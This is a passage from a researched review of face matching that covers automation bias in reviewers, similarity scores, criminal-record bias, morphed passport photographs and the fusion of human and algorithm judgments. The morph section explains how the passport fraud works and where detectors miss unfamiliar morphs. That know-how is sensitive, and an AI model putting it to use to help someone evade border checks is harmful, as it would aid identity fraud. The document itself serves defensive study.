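The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the criterion clearly differed between the two labels. Fysh and Bindemann had thought that labels might draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues argue that such distraction would have made people worse at telling faces apart, whereas the labels mainly changed how much similarity people required before answering "same". An officer who reviews watchlist alerts sees a "match" verdict every time, so a similar shift would make the officer more willing to accept the match in every case.

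It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). The shift was modest, averaging 0.39 points on the seven-point scale.

### Better with the algorithm, but worse than the algorithm alone

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested whether people do better with an algorithm than without one, which neither of the studies above measured. They ran five experiments with 608 people. Everyone judged 84 pairs of faces alone. Some then judged another 84 with an algorithm's answer on the screen, while a control group continued alone and did not improve. The real neural network behind the simulated algorithm had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers added errors.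 In most of the experiments, they put the errors on the pairs that were least clear-cut for the network.

| Advice | Algorithm alone | People before advice | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Verdict, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Verdict, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
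| Errors only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Poor algorithm, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor algorithm, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every accurate algorithm raised people's accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but no group came close to the algorithm's own accuracy. The poor algorithm did not measurably lower people's accuracy, even when they did not know how poor it was. People therefore did not follow the advice blindly and seem to have had some sense of its quality.

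Most of the lost accuracy came from under-reliance. The algorithm in the first row made two errors in 84 pairs, and the researchers told the people working with it that it was 97.6% accurate. Those people still got only about 70 pairs right, so they must have overruled at least 12 of its 82 correct answers.

People also missed errors that they could have caught. In the fifth experiment, one version of the algorithm was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Accuracy on those pairs fell when people saw the algorithm's wrong answer, although Carragher and Hancock had expected people to correct these obvious mistakes and so outperform the algorithm. The drop is strong evidence of automation bias.

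### How much reliance would be sensible

These results are easier to judge against an ideal reviewer, who weighs the advice perfectly. Suppose that half of all pairs show the same person and that the algorithm is equally accurate on both kinds. The ideal reviewer overrules it only when their own evidence favors the other answer by more than:

odds needed to overrule = a / (1 − a)

Here a is the algorithm's accuracy. The odds are 13 to 1 for the 92.9% accurate algorithm and 41 to 1 for the 97.6% accurate one.

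One group used an algorithm that they knew was 92.9% accurate. Before seeing its advice, they had an average sensitivity (d') of 1.70. Under the standard signal detection model, an ideal reviewer with that sensitivity would reach about 94% accuracy with the algorithm's help, but the group reached 84%. Better use of the advice could therefore have added about 10 percentage points, nearly all of it by no longer overruling the algorithm's correct answers.

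The ideal reviewer would also accept about three-quarters of the algorithm's errors. Someone of average ability is rarely certain enough to overrule such an accurate algorithm, so a missed error does not prove automation bias. The calculation assumes that the algorithm's errors are no harder for people to judge than other pairs. If they are harder, as Carragher and Hancock think likely, the ideal reviewer would catch even fewer.

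If an agency cares more about missing impostors than about total errors, its reviewers should overrule a "match" more readily, though they will then reject more genuine travelers.

### Advice from an algorithm that makes real errors

Kokje and colleagues used the actual output of FaceNet, an openly available neural network that was 92.9% accurate on their photographs. In their first experiment, 94 students judged one block of face pairs without advice and three with it. The researchers told the students that the algorithm was 95% accurate in one of the advised blocks and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure for the third. The advice in all three blocks came from FaceNet.

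The students did better with advice than without it when they believed the algorithm was 95% accurate or were given no accuracy figure. When they believed it was 70% accurate, the improvement was not statistically reliable. The differences between the three blocks with advice were not reliable either. Stating the algorithm's accuracy therefore had no clear benefit, which is consistent with Carragher and Hancock's results.

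Accuracy was 19 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and 29 points lower in the third experiment. These figures probably overstate the influence of the advice, because FaceNet was wrong on only 14 pairs, which may have been harder for people too. Fysh and Bindemann avoided this problem by rotating the labels, and found similar losses in accuracy when people checked each pair.

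Of the 94 students, 40 outperformed the algorithm in the block that gave its advice with no stated accuracy, and 30 and 31 did so in the other two blocks with advice. But 30 also beat it without any help, so most of these successes do not show that people and algorithms work well together. Each block had only 48 pairs, of which the algorithm got three or four wrong, so a student who was good at matching faces could also have beaten it with a little luck.

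### Trust and matching ability

Kokje and colleagues report that in a follow-up by Carragher's group, people more inclined to trust automation gained more from an algorithm's help. Those who equaled or beat the algorithm were also better than the rest at matching faces on their own. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people's initial ability did not predict how much they improved. The two findings about ability are compatible, because strong and weak matchers may improve by similar amounts while the strong ones still finish ahead.

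Trust in an algorithm grows with experience. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes earlier research in which almost half of the people who had initially distrusted an algorithm said afterward that it had helped them. Trust helped in these tests because the algorithms were far more accurate than the average person. But trust does not make people better at spotting the algorithm's errors, and Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment suggests that it can make them worse at this. An agency that wants staff to catch errors therefore has more reason to select for matching ability than for confidence in the software.

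### Time pressure and uncertainty

Hua and colleagues tested whether people rely more on an algorithm when they have less time. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the photographs disappeared, people gave an answer, saw the result from a simulated algorithm that was 92.3% accurate, and then gave a final answer. Average accuracy rose from 65% for the first answers to 79% for the final ones.

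| Viewing time | Final accuracy | Judgments switched between "same" and "different" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The algorithm helped most when people had only two seconds of viewing time, largely because their first answers were worse. When the algorithm was wrong, people's accuracy fell between their first and final answers, by 44% of its initial level with two seconds, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The differences between these falls were not statistically reliable, but the algorithm made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of time pressure.

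People changed their answers mainly when they felt unsure. Those who had been guessing switched to the algorithm's answer in 30% of cases when it was right and 33% when it was wrong, while those who had been certain switched in about 7% of cases either way. These percentages include cases in which the person already agreed with the algorithm, so the switching rates were higher when only disagreements are counted.

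The results fit research that Hua and colleagues cite, in which people moved further toward an algorithm's answer when surgical masks covered the faces. Relying on help with difficult cases is reasonable, but it means an agency gets the least independent checking on poor images, where algorithms also tend to make more errors.

Hua's experiment also suggests that asking for a first answer does not fully protect people from wrong advice. Participants still abandoned some correct answers they had already committed to. However, they could not look at the photographs again, whereas a reviewer who disagrees with the software usually can.

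### Similarity scores

A similarity score could in principle help reviewers decide when to doubt the algorithm's verdict, because algorithms make more errors close to the threshold. Carragher and Hancock showed some people scores from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The two wrong verdicts in each set had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than those of any correct verdict. People who saw the scores did not improve reliably more than those who saw only the verdicts.

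In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, similarity percentages from the FaceNet algorithm raised the average accuracy of 75 people by only 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy improved only on pairs the algorithm got right. When it was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentages, though this could be due to chance. They also chose "definite" answers more often. The scores for FaceNet's errors clustered around its threshold, so a score near the threshold was a useful warning sign, but people did not seem to use it.

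Showing the score without the verdict may be better. According to Kokje and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues tested this with a set of pairs in which only 10% showed different people, and told participants how rare such pairs were. People were no more accurate with scores alone than with verdicts, but they leaned less toward "same", which could be useful at a border. In Kokje's second experiment, people who saw verdicts also leaned toward "same" when only 5% or 10% of pairs showed different people, although nobody had told them the proportion.

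Scores might matter more in long candidate lists, where reviewers can use them to compare candidates. The Italian police system shows a percentage beside each of its 50 candidates, and officers are sometimes told to ignore it. Naser and colleagues therefore compared lists without percentages, lists with percentages, and lists with percentages and an instruction to ignore them. The table shows how often people picked someone when the target was not on the list.

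| Display | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages, with instruction to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several faces in a grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four faces in a column | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One face at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

When faces were shown one at a time, false picks roughly doubled if percentages appeared. However, the researchers found no statistically reliable effect of the percentages, either overall or in combination with how the faces were displayed. Each figure comes from only 20 people who judged five such lists each, so the increase may be due to chance, but the experiment does not show that percentages are harmless.

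When faces appeared one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages made an average of 47 side-by-side comparisons with the target, compared with 27 for people who saw no percentages. The extra checking did not make them more accurate. People who made more comparisons tended to do slightly worse, perhaps because those who were unsure checked more often.

### Criminal records and other case details

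Case details can sway even experienced examiners. Stewart and Kukucka describe an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier decisions after being told, falsely, that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Other studies have found that such information influences difficult comparisons more, which is worrying for face searches with blurred images.

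Stewart and Kukucka tested similar effects in two simulated police searches with 149 members of the American public. In each, participants compared a surveillance image of a real suspect with three candidates and could pick one or none. All the candidates were lookalikes whom the researchers had found online and presumed innocent.

In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most like the suspect, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But they picked the three candidates about equally often (38, 35 and 37 times), although with so few picks a moderate effect of the scores could have gone unnoticed. The candidate with the highest score also always appeared first, so position may have contributed to the difference in ratings.

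The other search paired candidates with biographies at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard.

| Biography | Average similarity rating | People who picked this candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 43 |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 22 |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 19 |

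About twice as many people picked the man with relevant convictions as picked either of the others. A criminal record may be relevant to an investigation, but it is not evidence of whether two photographs show the same face. If the record influences a reviewer's comparison, an investigator who then treats both the match and the record as evidence is counting the record twice.

Twenty-two participants picked a man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some had noticed the prison sentence but not its dates. Participants generally took in little of the information. When asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The details might have a stronger influence on people who read them more carefully.

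In the search with scores, 74% of participants picked an innocent man, as did 57% in the search with biographies. These figures show that people readily choose from a list even when the candidates look only moderately like the suspect. They do not measure bias, because nobody judged the same faces without added information.

The two searches also cannot show that biographies influence reviewers more than scores do. The first used white faces and the second used Black faces, and 69% of the participants were white. The other-race effect may have made the second search harder for most participants, and so left them more open to suggestion.

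### Whether the faces really look different

Stewart and Kukucka conclude that irrelevant information changed how participants perceived the faces, but the participants' ratings are only consistent with this and do not prove it. Participants knew that a higher score meant the algorithm had rated the faces as more alike, so some may have used the score itself to rate similarity. Howard and colleagues' experiment shows that labels can change ratings by shifting how much similarity people require before calling two faces a match, without measurably affecting how well they tell faces apart. In Hua's experiment, people changed their answers when they could no longer see a photograph.

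Beliefs can also strongly influence judgments of likeness. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which people rated an adult and a child as more alike if they thought the two were related, and this belief affected the ratings more than whether the two really were related. In another study, people compared four suspects with a computer-generated picture of the culprit's face. They gave the highest likeness rating to whichever suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly identified.

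If labels, scores or case details change only how much evidence reviewers require before they answer "same", an agency could ask them to require stronger evidence. If this information changes how similar the faces look to reviewers, they would have to compare the faces before learning anything else about the case.

### The lack of evidence from professionals

None of the face experiments described here tested professional reviewers. The volunteers knew their answers had no consequences, which may have made them careless. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence that people follow wrong advice less often when they have an incentive to be accurate. Facial examiners also take more time and state their conclusions more cautiously, which might make them harder to sway.

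But experience with an accurate algorithm could make professionals trust it too much, and the fingerprint studies show that expertise does not prevent bias. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared how much misleading information sways forensic experts and novices. The information swayed experienced crime scene investigators and students equally.

Untrained volunteers also resemble many people who use these systems. Stewart and Kukucka cite figures showing that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, and that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

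Police forces could adapt the fingerprint experiment to test their own reviewers. They would take searches with known answers, shuffle the candidates, assign scores and criminal records at random, and add a version with photographs alone. Half the lists should include the right person. Stewart and Kukucka's lists never did, so their study could not show how often misleading details cause a reviewer to miss a true match.

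## Morphed passport photographs that deceive people and algorithms

A second check is most useful when it catches errors that the first misses. A good morph, or blend of two people's faces, can pass as a photograph of either person and deceive both a human reviewer and an algorithm. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni introduced the problem to researchers in *The Magic Passport* (2014), which opens with a wanted man who cannot travel on his own passport and turns to a friend for help.

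### Why a genuine passport defeats later checks

*Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) describes how the fraud works. Someone with no criminal record applies for a passport with a photograph that blends their face with another person's. The photograph looks enough like the applicant for the passport office to issue the passport, and the other person then travels on it. Watermarks and special inks offer no protection, because the passport is genuine.

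The border officer doesn't know either person in a morph. Ngan and Grother (2025) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on morphs, that people easily recognize a blend of two faces they know, while a blend of two strangers looks like another stranger. The officer expects a photograph to differ somewhat from the traveler, so a partial likeness raises little suspicion. An algorithm usually gives a morph a lower similarity score than a true photograph of the traveler, but the score can still exceed the threshold for a match.

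Nobody knows how common morphs are. The cases that Ngan and Grother cite, including some in Slovenia, were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work.

### How often people accept morphs

In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017), 28 students played passport officers. Each student compared 49 photographs of "travelers" with passport photographs, without being told that some of the passport photographs were morphs.

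Kramer and colleagues thought these morphs were too crude, with visible flaws that a serious fraudster would remove. They made more realistic ones and tested them face to face. Forty-seven students approached strangers on a university campus, showed them a passport-sized photograph and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" Each of the 1,410 strangers judged one photograph.

| Photograph | Accepted on screen (Robertson) | Accepted face to face (Kramer) |
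|---|---|---|
| Same person | 91% | 83% |
| Equal blend of two people | 68% | 49% |
| Different person | 8% | 16% |

The more realistic morphs fooled people less often, perhaps because Kramer's team had only a small group of students to pair up, so the two faces in each morph were less alike. Meeting a person also gives more information than seeing a photograph, and people who judge a single image may take more care.

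The two studies also differed in that Robertson's team compared each morph with only one of the two people in it, while Kramer's team compared most morphs with both. Nearly all of those morphs looked more like one person than the other. For the person whom strangers accepted more often, the acceptance rate was 62%. This imbalance makes the fraud harder because the photograph has to pass as both people.

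When asked whether they had a reason to reject the photograph, only 15 of the 470 strangers who saw a morph mentioned anything like computer editing.

### What warnings and training achieved

In a second experiment, Robertson and colleagues warned 42 students about morphs, described the flaws to look for and let them answer "morph". The students accepted only 21% of equal blends as matches. The new answer may explain part of this improvement, since students in the first experiment had no way to report that an image looked odd but resembled the traveler. Individual students spotted between 14% and 100% of the equal blends, and some who made no errors with ordinary photographs were poor at spotting morphs.

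In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) tested training on 80 people, who had to find the morphs in sets of ten photographs. Those who received only tips went from detecting 50% of morphs to 71%. Those who also practiced on 20 pairs with feedback went from 45% to 79%. Both groups also wrongly flagged fewer genuine photographs.

Kramer and colleagues repeated this training with their more realistic morphs and tips written to suit them, and found no improvement. When people had to choose the morph from two photographs during practice, they were right 51% of the time, about chance, compared with 89% in the earlier study. The earlier training had apparently taught people to spot the flaws of one kind of morph.

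Tips may have helped a little in the face-to-face test, where strangers who had read them did better than chance. They identified 64% of the morphs but also labeled 36% of the genuine photographs as morphs. Border officers with that error rate would stop more than a third of honest travelers. Kramer's team concluded that no training is likely to work in the near future. That goes beyond their evidence, because they tested only short tips and 20 practice pairs.

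### Border guards and document professionals

Kramer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Ferrara's group in which border guards missed most morphs and did no better than university students and employees.

*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test, with 469 professionals from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport staff and document examiners. Each person judged 400 pairs of photographs, one trusted and one that might be a morph. Many of the trusted photographs came from a real border gate. The professionals averaged 64% accuracy, and a group of 103 students averaged 57%. In a second test, 410 of the professionals judged 180 photographs without a trusted image for comparison and averaged 59%.

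These averages are hard to interpret because 384 of the 400 pairs contained a morph. The individual scores appear to be plain percentages of correct answers, so someone who answered "morph" every time would have scored 96%. In the second test, where two-thirds of the photographs were morphs, the same strategy would have scored 67%, more than the average professional. The separate error rates are more informative:

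| Test | Morphs missed | Genuine photographs flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital image with a trusted photograph | 39% | 37% | 0.62 |
| Digital image alone | 38% | 45% | 0.41 |
| Printed and scanned image alone | 32% | 60% | 0.21 |

(The d' values are calculated from the average error rates.)

The professionals were therefore only slightly better than chance without a trusted photograph. The table covers unretouched morphs, but people missed retouched ones about equally often, so retouching may not fully explain why Robertson's and Kramer's training results differed.

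Long training in face comparison did not help either. People with more than five years of training averaged 62.5% with a trusted photograph, and those with none averaged 62.8%. Scores did rise during the test, from 58% on the first 100 pairs to 69% on the last 100, which Godage and colleagues see as support for training with many examples. But nearly every pair contained a morph, so scores would also have risen if people had become more willing to answer "morph". At a border, where morphs are presumably rare, officers who became more willing to answer "morph" would mainly stop more honest travelers.

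### How face recognition algorithms respond

NIST measures an algorithm's vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both of the people in them. NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation sets each algorithm's threshold to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons of ordinary photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026) reports that the most accurate algorithms are still highly susceptible to morphs. Over the past seven years, leading developers have greatly reduced how often their algorithms miss true matches, but the algorithms' vulnerability to morphs has barely changed.

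A higher threshold would stop more morphs but also reject more genuine travelers. The table uses made-up scores that follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 10. The average score is 80 for two photographs of the same person, 55 for a morph compared with one of the people in it, and 20 for two strangers.

| Threshold | Morphs accepted | Genuine travelers rejected | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
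| 50 | 69% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 31% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 70 | 7% | 16% | Almost none |

The most tolerant threshold stops nearly all ordinary impostors but lets most morphs through. An operator who tests the system only with photographs of strangers would therefore overestimate its security. Aging makes it harder to reject morphs without also rejecting genuine travelers, because a traveler with an old photograph may score no higher than a morph.

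Robertson and colleagues tested a smartphone with strict face recognition. It never unlocked when the stored photograph showed someone else, but it also refused genuine users in about 8% of attempts. When the stored photograph was an equal blend of two faces, the phone unlocked in 27% of attempts. This was an older consumer phone, so the figure does not apply to border gates.

### Software that looks for morphs

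Software can look for morphs in two ways. Single-image detection examines only the suspect photograph for traces of blending, so a passport office can use it on a new application. Differential detection compares the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a live image from a border gate. *Face Demorphing* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2018) describes one version, which uses the live image to partly reverse the blend and reveal the passport's legitimate owner.

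*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. These detectors have since improved greatly. In 2025, NIST reported that the best could catch up to 100% of morphs at the same false alarm rate if they had trained on morphs made with the same software. With unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across different kinds of morphs.

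Familiarity may also explain why a simple computer model outperformed people in Kramer and colleagues' study. The model was right about 68% of the time, but it had been trained on 172 images, half of them morphs made by the same method as those in its test. Differential detectors can also fail on unfamiliar images. Godage and colleagues tried two. One detected every morph and wrongly flagged only 4 to 6% of genuine photographs, while the other classified every photograph as a morph.

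AI-generated morphs make this problem more pressing, because each new generation method may leave different traces. NIST recently added two sets of morphs made with diffusion models, a common type of AI image generator. Biometric Update reports that NIST found single-image detectors still perform poorly on new kinds of morphs, but it gives no separate detection rates for the diffusion sets. It also reports that a leading differential detector catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one in 100 genuine photographs.

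Even that false alarm rate would create a lot of work at a border. If one traveler in 10,000 carried a morph, there would be 100 morphs among a million travelers. The detector would catch 72 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 people, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. Mei Ngan of NIST suggests first running such detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterward.

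Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the detector's threshold according to the risk of fraud and the number of alerts their staff can investigate. They also warn that adding a detector to an e-gate will make the gate reject more travelers. An agency could compensate by making the face recognition threshold more tolerant, but the gate would then accept more impostors and more of the morphs that the detector misses.

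The guidance recommends sending the traveler to a second inspection after an alert at a border. Officers there would look for blending flaws, compare scars, moles and ears, and take a new high-quality photograph to check against the one in the passport. A passport office can compare a suspect photograph with the applicant's earlier ones or search its whole database for matching faces. At a renewal, strong matches to two different people would be a warning sign.

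### When both checks fail on the same image

An agency might expect an officer and an algorithm together to stop most morphs, even if each misses many. That depends on whether they miss the same ones:

chance that both accept a morph = chance that the algorithm accepts it × chance that the officer accepts a morph the algorithm has accepted

Suppose a face recognition algorithm and a human reviewer each accept half of all morphs. If their errors are unrelated, 25% of morphs get past both. If they accept exactly the same morphs, 50% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. Some overlap is likely, because a morph that closely resembles the traveler should be harder for both to reject.

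None of these studies measured the overlap directly, but the test of professionals comes close. Godage and colleagues used commercial face recognition software to confirm that their morphs matched the gate photographs well. The professionals missed more than a third of the morphs, even though they knew they were looking for them. They caught many that would have fooled the software, but only by wrongly flagging a similar share of genuine photographs.

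An ordinary border check is likely to do worse. Officers may not be thinking about morphs, and the algorithm's "match" result may sway them. At an e-gate, they may not examine the traveler at all.

A fingerprint check is more likely to catch what people and face recognition algorithms both miss, because it does not rely on the photograph. Some countries store fingerprints or iris images in passports, and Ngan and Grother recommend comparing these with the traveler's own when a photograph looks suspicious. Agencies often collect fingerprints and iris images in person, so applicants have less opportunity to manipulate them.

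### Taking the photograph at the passport office

The most effective defense is for a passport officer to photograph the applicant in person and send the image straight into the system, so the applicant has no chance to submit a morph. This protects every later check that relies on the photograph, not just those at border crossings with better morph detectors.

In-person photography can require long journeys, so Ngan and Grother also suggest trained and vetted photographers who send images directly to the passport agency. An applicant could hold up a morph on a screen to an unsupervised photo booth or secure phone app, so these are less trustworthy and need software that detects such tricks.

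The guidance suggests that border gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to take live, supervised photographs, though it does not name those countries. A gate would also need to check when the country began requiring such photographs, because if passports last ten years, one issued with a morphed photograph the day before could remain in use for a decade.

Live capture does not prevent other kinds of fraud. A traveler can borrow a passport from someone who looks similar, and Kramer and colleagues mention realistic silicone masks as another threat. Border officers would still need to compare faces, but they could trust that the passport photograph shows only one person.

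## Combining independent judgments of people and algorithms

An agency can use a fixed rule to combine the independent ratings of a reviewer and an algorithm, rather than letting one overrule the other. This method, called fusion, also works with several people. Its benefit depends on how accurate the raters are and whether they make different mistakes.

### Why averaging ratings helps

Suppose three reviewers rate eight pairs of photographs from −3 (surely different people) to +3 (surely the same person). The ratings below are invented, and wrong answers are in bold.

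| Pair | Correct answer | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | +3 | +2 | **−1** | +1.3 |
| 2 | Same | **−1** | +2 | +3 | +1.3 |
| 3 | Same | +2 | **−1** | +2 | +1.0 |
| 4 | Same | +1 | +3 | +2 | +2.0 |
| 5 | Different | **+1** | −2 | −3 | −1.3 |
| 6 | Different | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2.0 |
| 7 | Different | −3 | **+1** | **+1** | −0.3 |
| 8 | Different | **+1** | **+2** | **+2** | **+1.7** |

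Each reviewer judges five pairs correctly, a majority vote gets six right, and averaging the reviewers' judgments gets seven right. The majority vote is wrong on pair 7 because two hesitant wrong answers outvote one confident correct answer. On pair 8, all three reviewers mistake a close lookalike for the same person, so combining their answers does not help.

The signal detection model gives a general formula for equally accurate reviewers:

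combined d' = d' × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between their errors. Two reviewers who each have an AUC of 0.90 would together reach about 0.965 if their errors were uncorrelated, and 0.93 if the correlation were 0.5. At that correlation, no number of reviewers could do better than two whose errors were uncorrelated.

### Votes and averages

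White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, formed random groups from the 300 people who had taken the full Glasgow test and used each group's majority answer. Groups of four were more accurate than individuals, and groups of 64 were right 99.5% of the time. Only two of the 300 people did better alone. Groups of eight or more formed from the 47 people who had scored below 83% alone averaged 85.4%.

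Groups of two did worse than individuals because the researchers counted a split vote as "same", so one mistaken partner was enough to match two strangers. Settling split votes with a coin toss would only give a pair the average accuracy of its two members. Combining ratings avoids this problem because the more confident partner has more influence. When 30 students rated the similarity of the Glasgow pairs from 1 to 7, the average AUC was 0.907 for individuals, 0.949 for groups of two and 0.988 for groups of seven. The best individual scored 0.986.

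On the harder 40-pair version, accuracy leveled off at about ten people, well short of a perfect score. Some pairs of strangers consistently looked more alike than some pairs that showed one person, so extra raters repeated the same errors. Groups of eight were more accurate when they rated how likely the photographs were to show the same person (AUC 0.971) than when they rated how similar the photographs were (AUC 0.892).

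Voting rules more elaborate than a simple majority do not seem to help. *Face matching as a majority* (Kramer and Javorková, 2024) compared several rules on three face matching tests, and a simple majority did best. Weighting each answer's popularity by people's average confidence brought no benefit. Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group expects, made accuracy much worse. A simple vote is therefore a reasonable choice for larger groups, but two reviewers need to give ratings because their votes can tie.

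### A second person or a second look

Averaging helps partly because it smooths out each person's own inconsistency. Carragher and Hancock (2026) measured this in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* by having 113 people take the 80-pair GFMT2 three times in one session.

| Ratings used | All pairs correct | Same-person pairs correct | Different-person pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 81.8% | 85.0% | 78.7% |
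| Three ratings from one person | 84.0% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| One rating from each of three people | 88.5% | 95.2% | 81.7% |

People often gave different answers to the same pair, on 21% of same-person pairs and 36% of different-person pairs. But asking other people helped more than asking the same person again. One person's ratings correlated at about 0.7 between attempts, while two people's correlated at 0.54. Both figures include agreement on correct answers, so they overstate how closely the errors matched. In a second experiment, waiting about a week between attempts made little difference to the benefit of averaging one person's ratings.

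Averaging three people's judgments reduced the rate of wrong matches on different-person pairs only from 21% to 18%. Participants became more biased toward answering "same" each time they repeated the test, and averaging cannot remove a bias that all the raters share. When the attempts were a week apart, the bias grew less, and the rate of wrong matches fell from 23% for one person to 15% for three. An agency that reviews lookalikes should therefore check how much combining judgments reduces false matches, because a rise in overall accuracy may come mostly from finding more true matches.

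### Discussion and overruling

Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, tested having two people discuss each pair of faces and agree on an answer. In their first experiment, with 60 students, people who worked together this way did better than people who worked alone. They also did better than people who gave their answers to an experimenter in the room, so the presence of another person does not explain the gain.

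In two further experiments, each with 18 pairs of students, the researchers compared each pair's joint score with the better partner's earlier score. On Glasgow photographs, the pairs averaged 93.9% and the better partners 90.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On harder photographs of male models, the pairs averaged 86.7% and the better partners 80.6%, a reliable difference. These comparisons may understate the benefit of discussion, because the partner who scored higher at first was more likely to have been lucky.

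Averaging two people's separate ratings seems to improve accuracy about as much as discussion does. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Jeckeln and colleagues (2018) in which students had an average AUC of 0.86 alone and 0.91 when they discussed each pair of faces with a partner. Averaging the partners' separate ratings worked about as well.

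Averaging also avoids some of the risks of discussion. Dowsett and Burton cite experiments in which people went along with a group's wrong answer, and witnesses who adopt one another's mistakes. Conformity may affect face matching less than it affects memory, since both people can keep looking at the photographs, but a confident colleague could still persuade a hesitant one to abandon a correct answer.

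If one person can overrule another and ignores the other's opinion, the result is only as accurate as the person with the final word.

### Selecting a team and averaging its answers

In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) tested both selection and averaging on a simulated passport check. In each of two sessions a week apart, 114 students reviewed 80 lists of four candidates. Half the lists included a photograph of the applicant taken an average of 9.6 years earlier. The researchers selected people based on their scores in the first session and measured the benefit using scores from the second.

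Selecting high scorers brought only modest gains, and averaging the team members' independent decisions brought further gains. The gains from selection were modest partly because general face tests predicted performance on the lists only moderately well. Scores on the 40-pair Glasgow test correlated at 0.46 with accuracy in the second session, compared with 0.60 for scores on the first session's lists. An agency building a team would therefore do better to test applicants on the task they will perform.

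### One examiner and an algorithm

Fusion can also combine people with software. In *Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans*, O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (2007) used partial least squares regression, a statistical method that learns from examples how to weight different sources of information. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports that the combination was more accurate than people or software alone.

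The 2018 study took simple averages of people's judgments on 20 difficult face pairs. Individual examiners had a median AUC of 0.93, and the average of four examiners reached 1.0. Three super-recognizers also reached 1.0, but ten students reached only 0.88, so adding more people did not make up for choosing much weaker ones. Averaging also reduced the differences between examiners. UNSW quotes co-author David White as saying that courts commonly hear from just one examiner, which is a problem when individual accuracy varies so much.

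The researchers then averaged each examiner's ratings with the rescaled scores of four neural networks.

| Network | AUC alone | Accuracy when averaged with one examiner |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.68 | No better than one examiner |
| 2016 | 0.76 | About the same as two examiners |
| 2017, first version | 0.85 | About the same as two examiners |
| 2017, second version | 0.96 | Better than two examiners (median AUC 1.0) |

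The best network was slightly more accurate than the typical examiner, which may partly explain why it helped an examiner more than a second examiner did. The 2016 network is stronger evidence that people and software make different mistakes, because it helped about as much as a second examiner even though it was far less accurate than one.

Fusion also reduced confident errors, and one examiner plus the best network did better on this measure than two examiners. A median AUC of 1.0 on 20 pairs means only that every same-person pair got a higher average rating than every different-person pair, not that the combination is infallible. An agency would still have to decide how high a rating must be to count as a match.

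### When a less accurate partner helps

A simple average gives both judges equal weight, so a poor judge can drag down a good one. If the two judges' errors are unrelated and their ratings are equally noisy, then:

combined d' = (d' of judge 1 + d' of judge 2) / √2

When two judges' errors are independent, the average of their ratings is more accurate than the better judge alone only if the weaker judge's sensitivity (d') is more than about 41% of the better judge's. If their errors are positively correlated, the weaker judge's d' has to be higher than that.

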